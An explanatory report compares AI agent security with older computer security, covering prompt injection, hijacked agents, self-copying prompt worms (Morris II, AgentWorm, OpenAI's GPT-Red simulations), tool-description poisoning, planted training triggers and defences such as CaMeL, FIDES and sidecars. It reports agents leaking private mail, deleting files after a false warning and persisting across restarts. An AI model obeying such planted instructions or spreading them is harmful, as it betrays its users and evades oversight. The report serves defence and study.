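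Training has therefore reduced the problem but has not provided the kind of guarantee that a parameterised query does. DeepMind's researchers and the Gray Swan study both recommend adding defences outside the model.

### Rebuilding the separation outside the model

CaMeL, from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, tries to do for agents what the parameterised query did for databases, by fixing the structure of the task before any outside text arrives. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes, which other people can edit.

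1. A planning model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program to fetch the notes, find the address and the document's name in them, fetch the document and send it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time and fetches the notes. The planning model never sees them.
3. A second model reads the notes and returns an address and a document name in a fixed format. It cannot call any tools, so text planted in the notes can make it return the wrong answer but cannot make it do anything else.
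4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it. Anything calculated from that value inherits the labels.
5. Before sending, the interpreter applies a fixed rule, for example that a document may go only to people who already have access to it. If the address belongs to a stranger, the interpreter stops or asks the user.

Planted text cannot add a step to the program, just as a strange surname cannot alter a parameterised query. It can still supply a false address in step 3, much as the ninth item in the buffer could direct the processor to the wrong routine. The rule in step 5 deals with this, so the protection depends on the quality of the rules people have written.

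On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84 percent for an agent with no defence. It also typically used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive. The guarantees cover actions and the movement of data, but not the accuracy of what the agent tells its user. If the user asks for a summary of an email, a sentence in the email can still make the summary misleading. Some covert channels of the kind Lampson described also remain. For example, a program that fetches a web page once for each item on a private list reveals the list's length to the page's owner.

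*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system from Microsoft researchers that lets an agent plan as it goes. For example, a user might ask the agent to check whether a customer's email is a complaint and, if so, to open a case.

1. The planning model chooses one tool call at a time, starting with a call to fetch the email.
2. Ordinary software gives the email two labels, one for how far to trust it and one for who may read it. These are the scales of Biba and of Bell and LaPadula.
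3. Because the email is untrusted, the software stores it under a name such as "email 1" and shows the planner only the name. The planner can pass "email 1" to another tool without reading it.
4. To find out whether it is a complaint, the planner sends a question to an isolated model that can answer only yes or no. Planted text may cause a wrong answer, but it has no room to pass on an instruction.
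5. If the planner needs the full text, it can open it, but its own label then drops to untrusted.
6. Before any action with serious consequences, fixed rules check the labels. An untrusted planner may not transfer money, for instance, and private data may go only to people entitled to read it.

Labels alone would soon stop the agent from doing much, because they spread to everything it produces. Storing untrusted texts where the planner cannot read them delays this. In the AgentDojo tests, an agent using both methods could securely complete a wider range of tasks than one using labels alone. Storing the texts separately helps least when the next step must depend on the content of an untrusted text.

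Christodorescu and colleagues point out that both designs also need tools with a clear purpose, so neither suits an agent that works only through clicks and keystrokes.

Either design would probably have protected a user from Alibaba Cloud's messages. The software would have treated the error text as a query result, and the plan would not have required the computer's login name. But an agent that cannot read error messages freely will be worse at recovering from ordinary errors.

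### Whether the threat is new

CAISI calls agent hijacking the "latest incarnation of an age-old computer security problem", the failure to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. David C argues that its similarity to earlier cases is dangerous because it leads people to expect a similar fix. They agree on how the attack works, and whether to classify it as an old or a new threat depends on how much of the harm the old controls can prevent.

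For many tasks, CaMeL and FIDES can prevent most prompt injection. They apply two old ideas, the separation of code from data and the security labels of the 1970s, in software around the model. CaMeL makes agents only slightly less useful on AgentDojo, which suggests that an agent can do many everyday tasks without letting strangers' text choose its steps. For these tasks, prompt injection is an amplified threat. However, AgentDojo's tasks are short and clearly stated, and real requests are often neither.

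Some old controls come from outside computing. Swindlers have long sent clerks false instructions, so when a letter gives a new bank account for a supplier, a careful firm phones the supplier on a number it already has. The same check would have caught the changed account in Alhindi's experiment. It works for actions that are rare and important enough to justify a person's time.

That leaves requests such as "go through my inbox and deal with whatever needs doing", where strangers' messages are supposed to determine what the agent does. A plan made before reading them would be empty, a yes-or-no answer would carry too little information, and a telephone call about every message would give the user more work than before. Withholding one element of the lethal trifecta would limit data theft but not other harms. For this kind of work, prompt injection is a new threat, as it was for the payments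 that capabilities could not protect.

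## Knowing who is at the other end

CaMeL and FIDES both label data by its source, so they must be able to identify that source. This was easy on a single shared machine, because the operating system started every program and recorded which user had asked for it. A network message arrives with a sender's name already on it, and anyone along the route could have written that name.

### An attacker on every line

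Ware's task force had worried about an intruder on a terminal line. Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, assumed a much stronger intruder, who could put a computer on every path in the network and use it to copy, alter or replay messages or send false ones. They admitted that this might seem extreme, but considered it the only safe assumption when designing a way to prove identity.

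Dolev and Yao (1983), in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, turned this intruder into a mathematical model, which researchers now call the Dolev-Yao attacker. The attacker has three powers:

- to obtain any message that passes through the network
- to start a conversation with any user, as a legitimate user of the network
- to be the person with whom any other user starts a conversation

*The Logic of Authentication Protocols* describes encryption in this model as a black box that the attacker can open only with the right key. Any successful attack must therefore exploit a weakness in the *protocol*, the agreed sequence of messages.

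In one of Dolev and Yao's examples, Alice sends Bob a secret encrypted so that only he can read it, with her name on the outside of the message. Bob confirms receipt by sending the secret back, encrypted for whoever the message names as its sender. An attacker intercepts Alice's message, replaces her name with their own and sends it on to Bob. Bob then returns the secret in a form the attacker can read.

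Alice can fix this by also putting her name inside the encrypted part. Dolev and Yao proved that this version is secure against their attacker. Adding a second layer of encryption makes the protocol insecure again, even though it looks like an improvement. The attacker can start new conversations with Alice and use her replies to remove the layers one at a time. Dolev and Yao concluded that informal arguments about protocols were prone to error, and they gave methods for checking two simple kinds of protocol.

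### Five messages and a replay

Needham and Schroeder's best-known protocol lets two people who share no key get one from a server they both trust. Alice already shares a secret key, KA, with the server, and Bob shares another, KB. In the table, {...}KA means the sender has encrypted everything in the braces with KA. NA and NB are *nonces*, numbers that their senders use only once.

| Message | Contents | Purpose |
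|---|---|---|
| 1. Alice to server | Alice, Bob, NA | Alice asks for a key for talking to Bob |
| 2. Server to Alice | {NA, Bob, CK, {CK, Alice}KB}KA | The server supplies a new conversation key, CK, and a sealed copy for Bob |
| 3. Alice to Bob | {CK, Alice}KB | Alice forwards the sealed copy, which only Bob can open |
| 4. Bob to Alice | {NB}CK | Bob challenges Alice to show that she has CK |
| 5. Alice to Bob | {NB − 1}CK | Alice returns Bob's number less one |

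Message 2 includes Bob's name and Alice's nonce, each of which prevents a different attack. Message 1 is not encrypted, so the attacker could change "Bob" to another name, and if the reply did not include a name, Alice would unknowingly talk to the wrong person. Without the nonce, the attacker could replay an old message 2 and make her reuse an old key.

Bob has no such protection when he receives message 3. Denning and Sacco (1981), in *Timestamps in Key Distribution Protocols*, considered what could happen if an attacker obtained an old conversation key:

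1. The attacker records message 3 while Alice and Bob are having an ordinary conversation.
2. Later, the attacker learns CK, perhaps by stealing it from one of their computers.
3. The attacker sends the recorded message 3 to Bob, who opens it and finds CK and Alice's name.
4. Bob sends a challenge. The attacker decrypts it with CK, subtracts one and returns the right answer.

Bob's challenge shows that the other party has CK, but not that the server issued CK recently. *Authentication Revisited* summarised the criticism as meaning that an enemy could impersonate Alice indefinitely. Even giving Alice a new secret key would not help, because the server sealed the recorded message with Bob's key.

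Denning and Sacco's remedy was to have the server add a timestamp, T, so that message 3 becomes {CK, Alice, T}KB and Bob rejects it if T is too old. This also makes messages 4 and 5 unnecessary. But everyone's clocks now have to agree closely enough, whereas Needham and Schroeder had avoided relying on a single network clock. The attacker can also resend message 3 while it is still fresh. The Security Protocols Open Repository's *Denning-Sacco shared key* shows that Bob would then believe Alice wanted a second conversation. He can prevent this by remembering the messages he has recently accepted.

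Neuman and Stubblebine write in *A Note on the Use of Timestamps as Nonces* that by 1993 most authentication services in everyday use relied on timestamps. One was Kerberos, a login system based on Needham and Schroeder's protocol.

### Trusting an address

Many computers of the 1980s used a much weaker check. On Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system, an administrator could list other machines as trusted, and their users could then run commands without a password. The system recognised a trusted machine by its network address, which the sender writes on each packet.

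A forger can put any return address on a message, but the reply goes to the address's real owner. This gave some protection, because a computer accepting a connection sends the caller a starting number, which the caller has to send back. Bellovin's *Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite* (1989) described how an attacker could work out that number without seeing the reply. Berkeley's software raised the number by a fixed amount every second and by half that amount for each new connection, so an attacker could open an ordinary connection, note its number and calculate the next one. The attacker could then pose as a trusted machine, confirm the connection with the predicted number and send a harmful command.

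The official specification called for a much faster counter, one that advanced about 250,000 steps a second. Bellovin calculated that this would not be enough either. An attacker who could time the network to within 10 milliseconds would have about 2,500 numbers to choose from. At five seconds per attempt, the attacker would have a reasonable chance of succeeding in about two hours and would almost certainly succeed within a day.

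Bellovin recommended cryptographic authentication such as Needham and Schroeder's. Seven years later, in *Defending Against Sequence Number Attacks*, he still expected such authentication to take a long time to arrive and proposed making starting numbers less predictable in the meantime. By then, the hacker Kevin Mitnick had used the attack on a security researcher's computers.

Bellovin's 2004 retrospective, *A Look Back at "Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite"*, reported that cryptographic protocols were now available for remote login, email and web browsing, and that new internet standards rarely allowed trust based on addresses. Cryptography had also proved harder to get right than the 1989 paper suggested. In 1996, researchers found a new flaw in Needham and Schroeder's second protocol, which was based on public keys. The protocol had been public for 18 years, and its essential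 part is only three lines long.

### From the outer wall to every door

In the meantime, many organisations protected their existing machines with a *firewall*, a barrier that controls traffic between an internal network and the outside. In *The Design of a Secure Internet Gateway*, Cheswick (1990) described AT&T's first gateway as "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy center". A check of 1,300 machines inside the company's Bell Labs had found known security holes in more than 300.

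AT&T's gateway kept out the Morris worm of 1988, which spread partly through trusted hosts. But the company also had a second, unguarded connection to the outside, and Cheswick admitted AT&T had been lucky. The replacement used two machines. AT&T assumed an attacker might take over the outer machine, so the inner one offered the outer one only a few services.

A firewall cannot check traffic that does not pass through it, so it effectively trusts everyone inside. In *Distributed Firewalls*, Bellovin (1999) argued that this no longer made sense when employees worked from home and outside companies had access to internal systems. He proposed writing the rules centrally but having every computer enforce them, using cryptographic certificates to identify senders wherever they were. For example, a company's computers would accept incoming mail connections only from its official mail machine, so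 an attacker who took over another internal computer could not use it to attack the mail software on the others.

*Zero trust* applies the same idea to every request for a company's data or services. In NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, a system checks the user and the device before each session, and doesn't trust them more for being on the internal network. The draft guide *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (NIST, 2022) adds the user's role, the device's condition and the sensitivity of what the user wants to reach to these checks. Zero trust extends the old principle of complete mediation from one computer to a whole organisation.

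Stronger proof of a party's identity does not settle what that party may do. In 2004, Bellovin thought the crucial question was often authorisation rather than authentication.

### What an agent's identity should show

A certificate can prove that a message came from a certain company's server. If the message is a request from an agent on that server to do something, the receiver may need to know more than that.

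| Fact | Why it matters | Who can vouch for it |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | Some models resist planted instructions much better than others | The company that runs the model |
| Which user | The agent should have no more access than the person it works for | The user's login system |
| Which task | Permission to comment on an issue should not extend to deleting the project | The system that recorded the user's request |

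The model is the hardest to check from outside, because a receiver sees only text and usually has to trust the operator about which model produced it. The task matters most for limiting harm. Tran and colleagues point out that ordinary access control identifies a user once and then allows everything that user is permitted to do, without considering the purpose of each request.

These facts are easy to lose when agents pass work to one another. Suppose Maria asks an assistant agent to arrange a trip. The assistant hands the job to a travel agent, also software, which tells a payments agent, "I handle bookings for Maria, and she has approved £900." The payments agent can verify that the message came from the travel agent, but its only evidence of Maria's approval is the claim in the message. An attacker who had misled the travel agent could make it write the same claim. Microsoft's list of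 failure modes for AI agents includes trust escalation between agents.

Message 3 of Needham and Schroeder's protocol suggests a remedy. Alice carried the sealed copy to Bob but could not change it because she did not have his key. Maria's login system could similarly seal a statement of her name, the task and the spending limit. The agents would pass it along, and the payments agent would check the seal and disregard anything the travel agent said about its own authority. The statement would also need an expiry time and a number that the payments agent accepts only once, or an attacker could replay the approval for one trip to pay for another.

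### A verified sender can be wrong

Needham and Schroeder assumed that each person had a secure computer to work on. If Alice's computer was secure, a message authenticated with her key contained what she meant to write. An agent may run on a secure machine and still write what an attacker wants, because the attack arrives in the material it reads, and its signature on the resulting message is genuine. In Alhindi's experiment, the coordinator that changed a supplier's bank account had received the attacker's note from another agent on its team.

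Bellovin had described a similar weakness in 1989. Computers called routers send one another announcements of which destinations they can reach, and each passes on the information it receives. Bellovin wrote that signing these announcements would be of limited use because a receiver could verify only the immediate sender, which might be passing on false information from routers further away. In 2004 Bellovin still considered routing the major exception to the general improvement in internet security.

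A router can check some of the messages it receives. If it has a list of its company's own networks, it can reject an outsider's claim to provide a route to them. An agent can similarly check a supplier's account number if the company has a trusted record of it. But it has no such record for most of what it reads, such as another agent's summary of a customer's complaint.

### A guard beside each agent

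Tran and colleagues propose enforcing rules on the path between an agent and everything else. Each agent has a *sidecar*, a separate program that intercepts its tool calls, file access and messages before they take effect. The sidecar can allow a request, remove sensitive parts, refuse it or ask the user. Its rules come from a *control plane*, a management system inside the company that the agents cannot reach. The sidecar also runs the language-model check for cases that fixed rules cannot settle.

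Much of this comes from research on computer networks in the 2000s.

| Earlier design | How it worked | Its counterpart for agents |
|---|---|---|
| SANE (2006) | A central server decided which computers could reach which services, and switches only enforced its decisions | The control plane sets policy, and agents cannot change it |
| Ethane (2007) | A central controller turned written policies into rules for simple switches, which all traffic had to pass through | Every action passes through a sidecar |
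| SIFF (2004) and TVA (2005) | Senders needed the receiver's permission, in the form of a capability, to send privileged traffic | An agent needs a capability to contact a service or share data |

The design also resembles Bellovin's distributed firewall, in which many machines enforce rules written by one office. But Bellovin moved the checks onto each computer partly because the computer had information about its intended task that a firewall could only infer from the traffic. This reasoning does not work for an agent, since an attacker may have changed what the agent is trying to do. The sidecar is a compromise because it is close enough to the agent to read a request before encryption hides it, but separate from the model that made the request.

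The design is weaker than the networks it borrows from in how it registers agents. When an agent starts, it declares its own role and trust level to the control plane, which uses them to decide the agent's capabilities. Unless someone else confirms the declaration, this is much like trusting the address a sender writes on a packet. Tran and colleagues say elsewhere that agents should get capabilities from a trusted authority, not claim them for themselves. The same rule should cover roles.

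### Where the decision belongs

In 1984 Saltzer, Reed and Clark set out the *end-to-end argument*, that a function belongs at the endpoints rather than in the network if only the endpoints can carry it out completely and correctly. For example, when one computer sends another a file, the network can check every link for errors. But a faulty disk at either end could still damage the file, so the two computers need to compare their copies anyway.

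Tran and colleagues argue that their proposal follows this principle. The endpoint is the agent, and an agent that strangers can manipulate cannot reliably prevent its own leaks. They conclude that control from outside "leaves no part of the job to be completed elsewhere".

This is convincing for rules about where an agent may send data. The sidecar can check the destination against a list, regardless of what the agent has read. It works only if the agent has no other way out, and OpenAI's agents found one in a shared package service.

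The argument is weaker when the destination is allowed and the agent must decide what to send there. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table for dinner, and the user's calendar mentions both a nut allergy and cancer treatment. The restaurant needs to know only about the allergy. Both are medical details about the same person, and both would go to the same approved recipient. A rule against sending medical information to restaurants would also stop the agent from mentioning the allergy.

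Tran and colleagues hope to write finer rules using *contextual integrity*, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In this theory, whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the roles of the sender and recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions under which it is shared. Software could check all of these if every piece of data were labelled correctly, for example with "dietary need" as a separate type from "diagnosis". But someone has to think of each distinction in advance, and recognising which type a sentence belongs to may mean relying on a language model again.

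The sidecar's model also relies partly on the agent for information about the situation. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could manipulate this information to get an improper disclosure approved, and that a sidecar has no control over data once it leaves the company. They offer a reference design but no test results showing how often its judgements would be right.

The user is also an endpoint, and often the only one who knows whether a disclosure is appropriate. By the end-to-end argument, the network can therefore enforce the user's decision but cannot fully replace it. Asking the user about every message would again lead people to approve requests without reading them. A sidecar is therefore most useful for blocking destinations and kinds of data that a task clearly does not need, which leaves the user with fewer decisions.

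### Forged names and honest carriers

Forged identity was an old threat that networking amplified. Bellovin, for example, traced challenge-and-response passwords to military systems for telling friend from foe. Networks gave impostors many more targets, so engineers had to find ways to distribute keys among people who had never met.

The threat of impersonation has carried over to messages between agents. Signatures and certificates still stop an outsider from posing as a company's agent, provided the company protects its keys. The threat is amplified when agents delegate work, because agents can create other agents during a task and each handover is another chance to claim authority falsely. A sealed, dated statement from a trusted server still works, but it has to cover each task as well as each user and machine.

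None of these controls address hostile content from an honest sender, so that threat needs a different verdict. Authentication can even make such content more dangerous if the receiver trusts a message more because a colleague's agent signed it. A safer rule, which follows from Biba's work, is that a message should have no higher trust level than the least trustworthy thing its sender has read. The sidecar would have to label the message with that level, since a misled agent might label its own message wrongly.

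Tran and colleagues' design does not yet do this, because it checks only what leaves an agent. They consider incoming messages much harder to check, since a malicious sender can avoid the channels the sidecar can inspect. They suggest that senders attach verifiable labels. This could work between companies that trust each other's software, but a stranger's label would only prove who wrote it.

When the receiving agent needs only a few facts, such as an invoice number and a total, the methods that separate data from instructions can remove most of the danger, so the threat counts as amplified rather than new. But teams of agents often exist so that one can act on another's findings. If those findings come from text written by strangers, a low trust label would stop the receiver from doing its job and a high one would let the attack through, so the threat counts as new for that kind of work.

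## Attacks that spread and parts supplied by strangers

A message that misleads an agent may also make it send the same message to other agents. Computer networks have had a similar problem. On 2 November 1988, Cornell graduate student Robert Morris released a program that broke into computers on the Internet, copied itself onto them and used each one to attack more. Within hours it had disrupted most of the major research centres in the United States.

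### The Morris worm

In *The Internet Worm Program*, Spafford (1988) used three reconstructions of the program's code to work out how it operated. Spafford called it a *worm*, a program that runs by itself and sends complete working copies of itself to other machines. A *virus* attaches itself to another program and runs only when that program does. Researchers at Xerox had built worms between 1979 and 1981 to do useful work across a network, and a few had escaped during tests. But in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, Spafford describes the 1988 worm as the first major attack on a whole network.

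The worm had four ways into a machine, and people already knew about the weakness behind each one.

| Way in | What the worm did | Earlier knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Mail program | Used a testing feature that accepted commands in place of an address | Ware's task force warned in 1970 about entrances that developers left open for convenience |
| Status service, which gave out users' names and phone numbers | Caused a buffer overflow | Anderson's panel described a similar attack in 1972 |
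| Weak passwords | Tried users' names, a list of 432 words and then the machine's own dictionary | Metcalfe complained about easily guessed passwords in 1973 |
| Trusted hosts | Ran commands on machines that trusted the infected one | This was a deliberate convenience, and some sites discouraged it |

Password guessing was easier because each machine kept its users' passwords, in scrambled form, in a file that anyone on the machine could read. The worm scrambled its guesses the same way and looked for matches in the file. It did not have to try logging in, so a limit on failed attempts would not have stopped it. When it found a password, it tried that password on other machines where the same person had an account.

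Machines slowed down or stopped because too many copies of the worm were running on them. Each copy looked for others on the same machine, and when two met, one was supposed to shut down, but it first spent time guessing more passwords. One copy in seven skipped the check and never shut down, so a machine that received 70 copies would keep about 10 running. Copies also kept attacking nearby machines when their attempts on distant ones failed. After 12 hours, a copy cleared its record of the machines it had already infected and could infect them again.

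The usual estimate that the worm infected about 6,000 computers has a weak basis. GAO (1989), a report by the US General Accounting Office, traced the figure to press accounts. Someone at MIT had reportedly estimated that the worm infected 10 percent of the machines there, and others applied that percentage to the whole Internet, which had about 60,000 computers. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network thought the true number was between 1,000 and 3,000, and estimated the cost at between $100,000 and $10 million.

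The worm did not destroy files or steal private data, though experts told GAO that a few changes to the program could have made it do so. Most sites had removed it within two days.

The network let the worm spread without anyone's help. Earlier viruses mostly infected personal computers and needed people to carry them between machines, usually unknowingly. Morris needed no accounts on the machines the worm reached, and each infected machine attacked others. A careful site could be infected through a careless one it trusted. The worm was an amplified threat, because the old controls would still have blocked every way in and the machines could have done their work with those controls in place.

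### Why some outbreaks grow

In a simple model of how a worm spreads, let *R* be the average number of machines that each infected machine infects. On average, one infected machine leads to *R* new infections in the first generation, *R*² in the second and *R*^*n* in the *n*th. If *R* is above 1, the outbreak grows. If *R* is below 1, the outbreak dies out after infecting an average of 1/(1 − *R*) machines, including the first.

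*R* is roughly the number of machines a worm tries from each one it infects, multiplied by the share that run software it can attack and by its chance of success against each of those. The table shows invented figures for a worm that tries 10 machines per infection.

| Network | Share with software it can attack | Chance of success | *R* | New infections in the sixth generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
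| Mixed software | 20% | 40% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Uniform software | 60% | 40% | 2.4 | 191 |
| Uniform software and automatic trust | 60% | 80% | 4.8 | About 12,200 |

In the mixed network, the outbreak stops after about five machines. Making the software more uniform triples *R*, and also letting machines trust each other automatically doubles that. The model leaves out the time between generations. It also doesn't account for a worm eventually running out of new machines, so it describes the start of an outbreak better than the end.

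In 1988, about three-quarters of the computers on the Internet ran some version of Unix, but the worm could run on only two types of machine, the VAX and the Sun 3. Small differences in software also affected whether an attack worked. The attack on the status service worked on VAX machines but only crashed the service on Suns, because Morris had not written a Sun version.

Variety also makes flaws harder to repair. One manufacturer told GAO that it had to prepare about 12 different repairs for a single flaw because it sold several types of computer, each with several versions of Unix. Disconnecting from the network lowers *R* by reducing the number of machines a worm can try, but in 1988 it also kept some sites from receiving the repairs. Researchers at Berkeley had published the first countermeasures in less than 12 hours.

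The model also shows that an imperfect control can stop an outbreak if it brings *R* below 1.

### A compiler that nobody can check by reading

The worm had to break into each machine, but people install most software willingly, and much of it comes from strangers. One precaution is to read a program's source code before using it. In the 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed why this is not enough. Thompson's example had three steps:

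1. Change the compiler's source code so that whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password that opens any account. The login program's own source stays clean.
2. Add a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles a new version of itself, it inserts both changes.
3. Compile this altered source, install the result as the official compiler, and then put the original source back.

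Anyone can now read the source of both programs, find nothing wrong and recompile everything, but the new login program will still accept the secret password. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code could protect a user from an untrusted compiler. He had first read of the idea in a 1974 Air Force study of Multics, in which Karger and Schell described a trap door of this kind.

David A. Wheeler later developed a way to test for such a compiler using a second, independent one. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has no trap door, the final program should be identical to the one it produces from its own source. If the two differ, the tester needs to find out why. The test works only if the second compiler does not contain the same trap door and compiling the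 same source always gives the same result.

Language models are harder to check because training produces billions of numbers, not source code that a reviewer could read to learn what the model will do. Someone who can tamper with the training may be able to plant a behaviour that appears only in response to a certain phrase. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a benchmark that covers eight ways of planting such behaviour. Wheeler's comparison would not reveal a planted behaviour, because two models trained separately would differ even if nobody had tampered with either. Developers can still check the model's actions with separate software.

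### Prompts that copy themselves

In 2024 Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated Morris II, a worm made of text. In the laboratory, they built an email assistant that stored incoming messages and looked up relevant ones when it drafted a reply. One message contained instructions for the model to copy the whole message into its reply, along with private information from the user's other mail. The recipient's assistant then stored the reply and could repeat the process.

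Later worms depended less on their surroundings. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes a worm that takes over an agent after a single message. It changes the agent's settings so that it survives a restart, runs the attacker's commands each time the agent starts and sends itself to every new agent it meets. The researchers tested it with five language models on a controlled network. They also examined public configurations of the agent software and found that none enabled the controls that would have stopped the worm. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a worm that spreads between different agent products through files the agents save and later reload, so using a variety of products does not necessarily stop it.

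*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI found its own models could copy malicious prompts. The company uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to look for weaknesses. In one simulation, an agent had to answer an email containing hidden instructions to attach the full original message, so its reply carried the same instructions to the next person. In another, a false system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. Both examples showed one agent copying the text, but neither showed a second agent receiving it and copying it again.

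OpenAI saw no effects outside its simulations, and none of these works describes a self-copying prompt spreading among agents in ordinary use. However, a conventional worm spread through shared software in September 2025, stealing developers' publishing credentials and using them to release infected versions of their other packages. The US cybersecurity agency CISA reported that the worm had compromised more than 500 packages on npm, a public collection of JavaScript code. Agents that install packages for their users depend on npm and similar collections.

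OpenAI plans to train future models not to copy such prompts. Under the growth model, even imperfect training could help. Suppose a misled agent sends 50 emails and 10 of the recipients have agents that read mail automatically. If each of those agents follows the instructions 5 percent of the time, *R* is 0.5 and the outbreak soon ends. The same 5 percent failure rate would be poor protection against an attacker who could keep trying new messages on one user.

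This average can mislead because many agents use the same model. If the text nearly always works on one popular model, and 5 of the 10 agents use that model, *R* is close to 5. An attacker can look for such a text before releasing it. One template in Dziemian and colleagues' competition worked on nine models.

A filter that blocks copied text would also block ordinary email replies that quote the message they answer. Passing on only a few fixed facts, as Alhindi did with invoices, would stop the copying. A self-copying prompt is therefore an amplified threat where agents need to exchange only such facts. It is new where they have to exchange free text and act on it, for the same reason other prompt injections are.

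### Worms that choose their own attacks

An AI system could also spread by breaking into machines, as the Morris worm did. A traditional worm depends on flaws that its author knew about in advance, so defenders can stop it by repairing those flaws. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a worm that works out a separate attack for each machine it targets, so repairing one flaw does not stop it if the machine has another.

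In the growth model, this raises the share of machines the worm can attack. Varied software gave good protection in 1988 because one flaw affected only some of the machines, but it is less effective against a worm that can look for a different flaw in each machine.

Such a worm also needs computing power to run its model. According to *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026), Anthropic described a program in October 2026 that could split itself among 15 Android TV boxes and use a little of each one's power. Anthropic said AI worms were "months away" and that small connected devices were particularly at risk because their owners and makers repair them less often.

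The basic controls are still repairing known flaws, limiting each machine's access and separating networks. These worms are an amplified threat because they exploit the same kinds of weakness but will leave defenders less time to find and repair those weaknesses.

### OpenClaw's first weeks

OpenClaw, an open-source system for running a personal AI agent, showed how quickly agents can come to depend on strangers' software. Microsoft reports that OpenClaw launched in January 2026 and that people used it to create more than 2,100 agents in the first 48 hours. It had a marketplace where anyone could offer plugins, called "skills".

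A security audit soon after the launch found 512 flaws. One let an attacker run commands on a user's computer after a single click. Within the first week, more than 1,800 installations were exposed to the internet and leaking passwords or access keys. The marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins, including some that were advertised as trading bots but stole login details.

These numbers are hard to convert to rates because Microsoft's article does not give the total number of plugins or installations. It also does not name the audit or break down the 512 flaws by severity. Most of the problems it describes are familiar. The exposed installations resemble the ARPANET's unguarded dial-in machines of 1973. A trading bot that steals passwords is a *Trojan horse*, a program that appears useful but does something harmful. Anderson's panel considered dishonest developers in 1972.

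The old controls still apply. A marketplace can require reviews and verified publishers, and a user can run a plugin in a sandbox without access to saved passwords. The threat is greater because plugins spread quickly to many people and often receive broad access to users' accounts.

### Flaws in MCP servers

MCP servers provide better evidence about how many of these flaws are ordinary programming errors. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) used automated tools to scan 222 fairly popular servers written in Python. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) scanned far more servers for three well-known types of flaw and confirmed each one by getting an agent to trigger it. Huang and colleagues compared what servers could do with their intended purpose, then tested some of them for file-access flaws.

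| Study | Sample | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 222 servers | 15,962 possible weaknesses, in 191 of the servers | No test of whether each weakness was usable in an attack |
| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 code repositories | 106 confirmed flaws | Covers only three types of flaw |
| Huang and colleagues | 4,806 servers | 787 could use files although their main purpose was something else | Many servers have a legitimate reason to save files |

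Kumar and colleagues classed only 3.9 percent of their findings, or about 620, as related to prompts, and even these included cross-site scripting, an old problem on websites. Most of the other findings were also familiar. Missing permission checks made up 30.4 percent, exposed sensitive information 15.9 percent, missing login checks 15.3 percent and SQL injection 6.7 percent. By this count, at least 96 percent of the weaknesses in the code were ordinary software errors.

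That percentage is a rough estimate. Automated scanners raise false alarms. Sun and colleagues measured false-alarm rates of 24.6 to 43.1 percent for two other tools that check MCP servers. A missing login check may also be harmless in a server that runs on one person's laptop and accepts requests only from that person's agent.

The count also reveals little about how the flaws combine. Among servers with weaknesses in their tools, 87 percent also had weaknesses in the group that includes access control. That is not much more than chance would produce, because at least 154 of the 191 servers with any weakness, or about 81 percent, lacked a permission check. Kumar and colleagues take the overlap as a sign that poor access control helps attackers reach other flaws, but an overlap this close to chance is weak evidence for that.

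The confirmed flaws were often simple mistakes. Sun and colleagues found one in Bytebot, an agent that operates a computer. Its file-writing tool inserted the file's name into a system command without checking it, so an attacker could put a command in the name and gain full control inside the agent's enclosed environment. Huang and colleagues describe a server that checked only whether a file's location began with the name of an allowed folder. If the allowed folder was "project", the server would also accept files in "project-private".

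These flaws have carried over to AI agents, and some are now easier to reach because an attacker can do so through text that an agent reads. Programmers can still prevent the harm by checking the name inside the tool.

The number of officially recorded flaws depends heavily on how hard people look for them. Microsoft reports that 99 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of software flaws) appeared for MCP-related software in 2025. Sun and colleagues' project alone led to 67 CVEs. The catalogue mainly records mistakes in software, so it is a poor guide to how often someone deliberately publishes a malicious tool.

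### Instructions in a tool's description

Code scanners can miss an attack written in plain language. Each MCP tool comes with a description that helps the model decide when and how to use it. In *tool poisoning*, an attacker puts instructions for the model in that description. For example, a currency converter's code might be sound, while its description includes a request to read the user's saved passwords and enter them in a "notes" field before each conversion.

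The model may read the description as soon as the user connects the server, before anyone uses the converter, so the text can also affect how the model uses other tools. Microsoft now classifies this kind of attack as a software supply chain threat.

In *MCP Pitfall Lab*, Hao and Tan (2026) tested poisoned descriptions and two related attacks on agents that handled email, documents and cryptocurrency. They completed 2,579 runs with four models and checked the record of tool calls, because an agent's account of its own actions could be wrong.

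| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Instructions in a tool's description or input format | 22.6% |
| A malicious server that misleads the agent while it works | 34.5% |
| Instructions in an image | 38.7% |
| All runs | 31.9% |

These rates apply to attacks that the researchers designed for their own test scenarios. They do not measure how many public servers are malicious or how often users install malicious ones.

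Hao and Tan propose listing each server's parts, including its tool descriptions, potentially dangerous inputs and the checks on those inputs. Developers can use the list to find weak points, such as an email tool that accepts any recipient. When the researchers strengthened their example servers, the number of problems found this way fell from 27 to 16.

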